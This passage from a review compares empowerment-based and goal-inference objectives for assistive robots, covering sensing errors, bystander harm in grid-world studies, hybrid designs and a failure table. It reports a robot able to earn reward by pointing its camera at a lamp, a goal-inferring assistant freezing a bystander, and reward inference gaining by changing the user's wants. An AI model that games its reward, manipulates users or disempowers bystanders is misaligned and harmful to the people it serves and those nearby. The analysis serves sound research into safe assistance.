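AvE requires a list of the actions the person could take, while ESR requires the robot to observe the actions they do take. Suppose a user presses up and down equally often, the switch works perfectly, and the robot misreads 12% of the presses. The measured influence falls from 1 bit to 0.47, although the user's real control hasn't changed. ESR may therefore undervalue the choices that users with faint or irregular gestures find hardest to express. Misread actions also make reward inference less accurate, but a robot using it can ask a question and interpret the answer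 as evidence about the goal.

ESR also assumes that the person and the robot observe the same state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that a robot able to restrict its own observations might earn reward without helping anyone. For instance, a robot that kept its camera on a lamp would record 1 bit of influence whenever the user was equally likely to turn the lamp on or off, even if the robot did nothing to help them get dinner.

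### People the robot isn't helping

An assistive robot usually works near people other than its user, such as a partner, a carer or another resident. If it clears one resident's path by pushing a box into a neighbour's doorway, it gives the resident more control and the neighbour less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of conflict with a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 × 5 grid. The user and the bystander each moved towards a goal and got a new one after reaching it.

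The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability. On each layout, they trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps and compared it with its value when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than the random one did.

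| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In these results, the range for empowerment alone is 27% to 56%. The paper's summary range of 27% to 96% covers both objectives. Goal inference disempowered the bystander more often at every level, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last two rows.

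The rates in the middle of the range are hard to interpret. The paper's definition includes any loss of control, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander no differently from a random one could score near 50% by chance. The 96% is much clearer evidence of harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. Empowerment was calculated as if the bystander moved at random, so the assistant that used it had less reason to interfere.

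The empowerment assistant also caused harm that the goal-inferring assistant did not. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on top of the goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and both assistants left the box there because the user had no reason to go to that corner.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. The ordinary empowerment assistant reduced the bystander's control in 106 of these. The joint objective increased the bystander's control in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The researchers don't claim to know how much weight each person should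 get. A robot would also need to know which actions every bystander could take, which is impractical in a busy care home.

These experiments estimated empowerment by simulating random actions, as AvE does, so they don't show how ESR would affect bystanders. The ESR paper considers only one person, but it acknowledges that designers have to choose whose empowerment to increase. It adds that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a robot that reduces someone's control.

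### What supporters of empowerment reply

The papers that propose these methods concede several of the objections but argue that the alternatives have worse problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that the mutual information between a person's actions and the future is well defined for any behaviour, including behaviour that maximises no reward. Reward inference has to fit a reward function even to such behaviour, and a robot that acts on a slightly wrong one can do harm. On this view, measuring the mutual information is safer than inferring a reward.

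This is a good argument against trusting an inferred reward, but the switch example shows that a well-defined quantity can still be the wrong one to maximise. The user with the tremor has 0.93 bits of influence over which drink arrives, but would rather always get water.

The same paper also responds to the objection that robots may create options nobody wants. Effective empowerment covers only the outcomes that the user's own behaviour leads to, so the robot concentrates on places they go. This works well for someone who regularly goes to several places, but less well for someone with a single firm goal, because the robot gets no reward for making access to that goal reliable.

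*AvE* argues that control can be valuable in its own right. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person past them or clear a path so they can get through on their own. Goal inference doesn't distinguish between the two if both get the person to the same place. Empowerment favours clearing the path, which the paper presents as protection against an assistant so helpful that it becomes constricting. People's experience of shared autonomy gives the argument some support. For example, one participant in Javdani and colleagues' study disliked an arm with "a mind of its own". But how much control a person wants varies, and the empowerment objective doesn't represent this.

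Ji and colleagues are more cautious. They consider their guarantee a partial answer to an old conjecture that empowerment is useful for a wide range of goals, and they say the conjecture is not true in general for current versions of empowerment. They recommend developing objectives in which differences in information correspond more closely to differences in reward.

### Combining empowerment with goal inference

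*AvE* proposes using both goal inference and empowerment, which makes sense because goal inference is fast when it is right and empowerment limits the damage when it is wrong. Farhadi and colleagues found that a robot should help less when it is uncertain of the goal, which suggests when to switch to empowerment. Their work doesn't involve empowerment, but a robot that is unsure which of two cups the person wants could still make both easier to reach.

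Suppose that steering towards the right cup saves the user 6 seconds, steering towards the wrong one costs them 24, and moving both cups closer saves 3 seconds whichever they want. If b is the robot's belief in its best guess, steering is better when

6b − 24(1 − b) > 3

which means when b is above 0.9. In the original example with β = 2, the robot would move both cups closer after the first push, when b is 0.88, and start steering after the second, when b is 0.98. The user gets some help straight away and faster help once their goal is clear.

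This rule relies on b, which soon approaches 1 for the wrong object if the user has the controls reversed or wants the sugar bowl that is behind the tea. A hybrid that uses empowerment only when the robot is uncertain therefore inherits the worst errors of reward inference.

A safer version would apply empowerment as a limit even when the robot is confident. It could help with the most likely goal only in ways that keep other objects within reach. For example, the robot might move the tea towards the user and to one side, leaving the sugar bowl accessible. This would barely inconvenience a user who really wants tea. But a strict limit would also prevent the robot from helping someone into bed, so users would need a simple way to override it.

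Goal inference could in turn improve the measure of empowerment. Fu and colleagues stress that the choice of candidate goals is critical. A robot could count how many of those goals the user can reach, instead of every distinguishable state. The choice between hot and cold drinks would then carry more weight than a thousand positions within a millimetre. The problem of missing goals would return, but less severely, because a robot that keeps many candidate goals within reach will often keep an unlisted one within reach too.

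The better landings with an empowerment bonus in Lunar Lander support mixing the two objectives, but not any particular rule for switching between them.

### The errors side by side

In the table, "argument" means that the conclusion follows from the definitions or from a worked example, without an experiment or a formal proof.

| Failure | Reward inference | AvE | ESR | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
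| The goal is missing from the list | Helps with a wrong goal or blocks the right one | Avoids it | Avoids it | Experiment with simulated people for reward inference and AvE; argument for ESR |
| Random slips | Becomes too confident if β is too high | Its score doesn't depend on them | Counts them as influence over a short horizon | Experiment with simulated people for reward inference; argument for AvE and ESR |
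| Reversed controls | Becomes certain of the wrong goal | Infers no wrong goal but doesn't correct the user | Infers no wrong goal but doesn't correct the user | Theorem for reward inference; argument for AvE and ESR |
| Limited ability | Mistakes limits for preferences | May credit actions the user can't perform | Counts only what the user does, so may miss what they could learn | Experiment with real people for reward inference; argument for AvE and ESR |
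| The goal changes | Locks in to the old goal | Avoids it | Keeps no goal, but its representations can be out of date | Argument |
| The robot changes what the user wants | Can earn more by doing so | Gains nothing directly | Can earn more by making the user's choices more varied | Theorem for reward inference; argument for AvE and ESR |
| The user cares about some differences more than others | Tries to learn which ones, with the errors above | May add control the user doesn't value | May add control the user doesn't value | Theorem about an agent's own skills; argument for assistance |
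| The goal reduces the user's options | Helps if it infers the goal correctly | Can obstruct the goal | Can obstruct the goal | Experiment for AvE; argument for reward inference and ESR |
| The robot can't observe the user's actions reliably | Loses evidence, but can ask | Needs only a list of possible actions | Underestimates the user's influence | Argument |
| Bystanders lose control | In 49% to 96% of layouts | In 27% to 56% of layouts, with a similar estimate of empowerment | Unknown | Experiment with simulated people |
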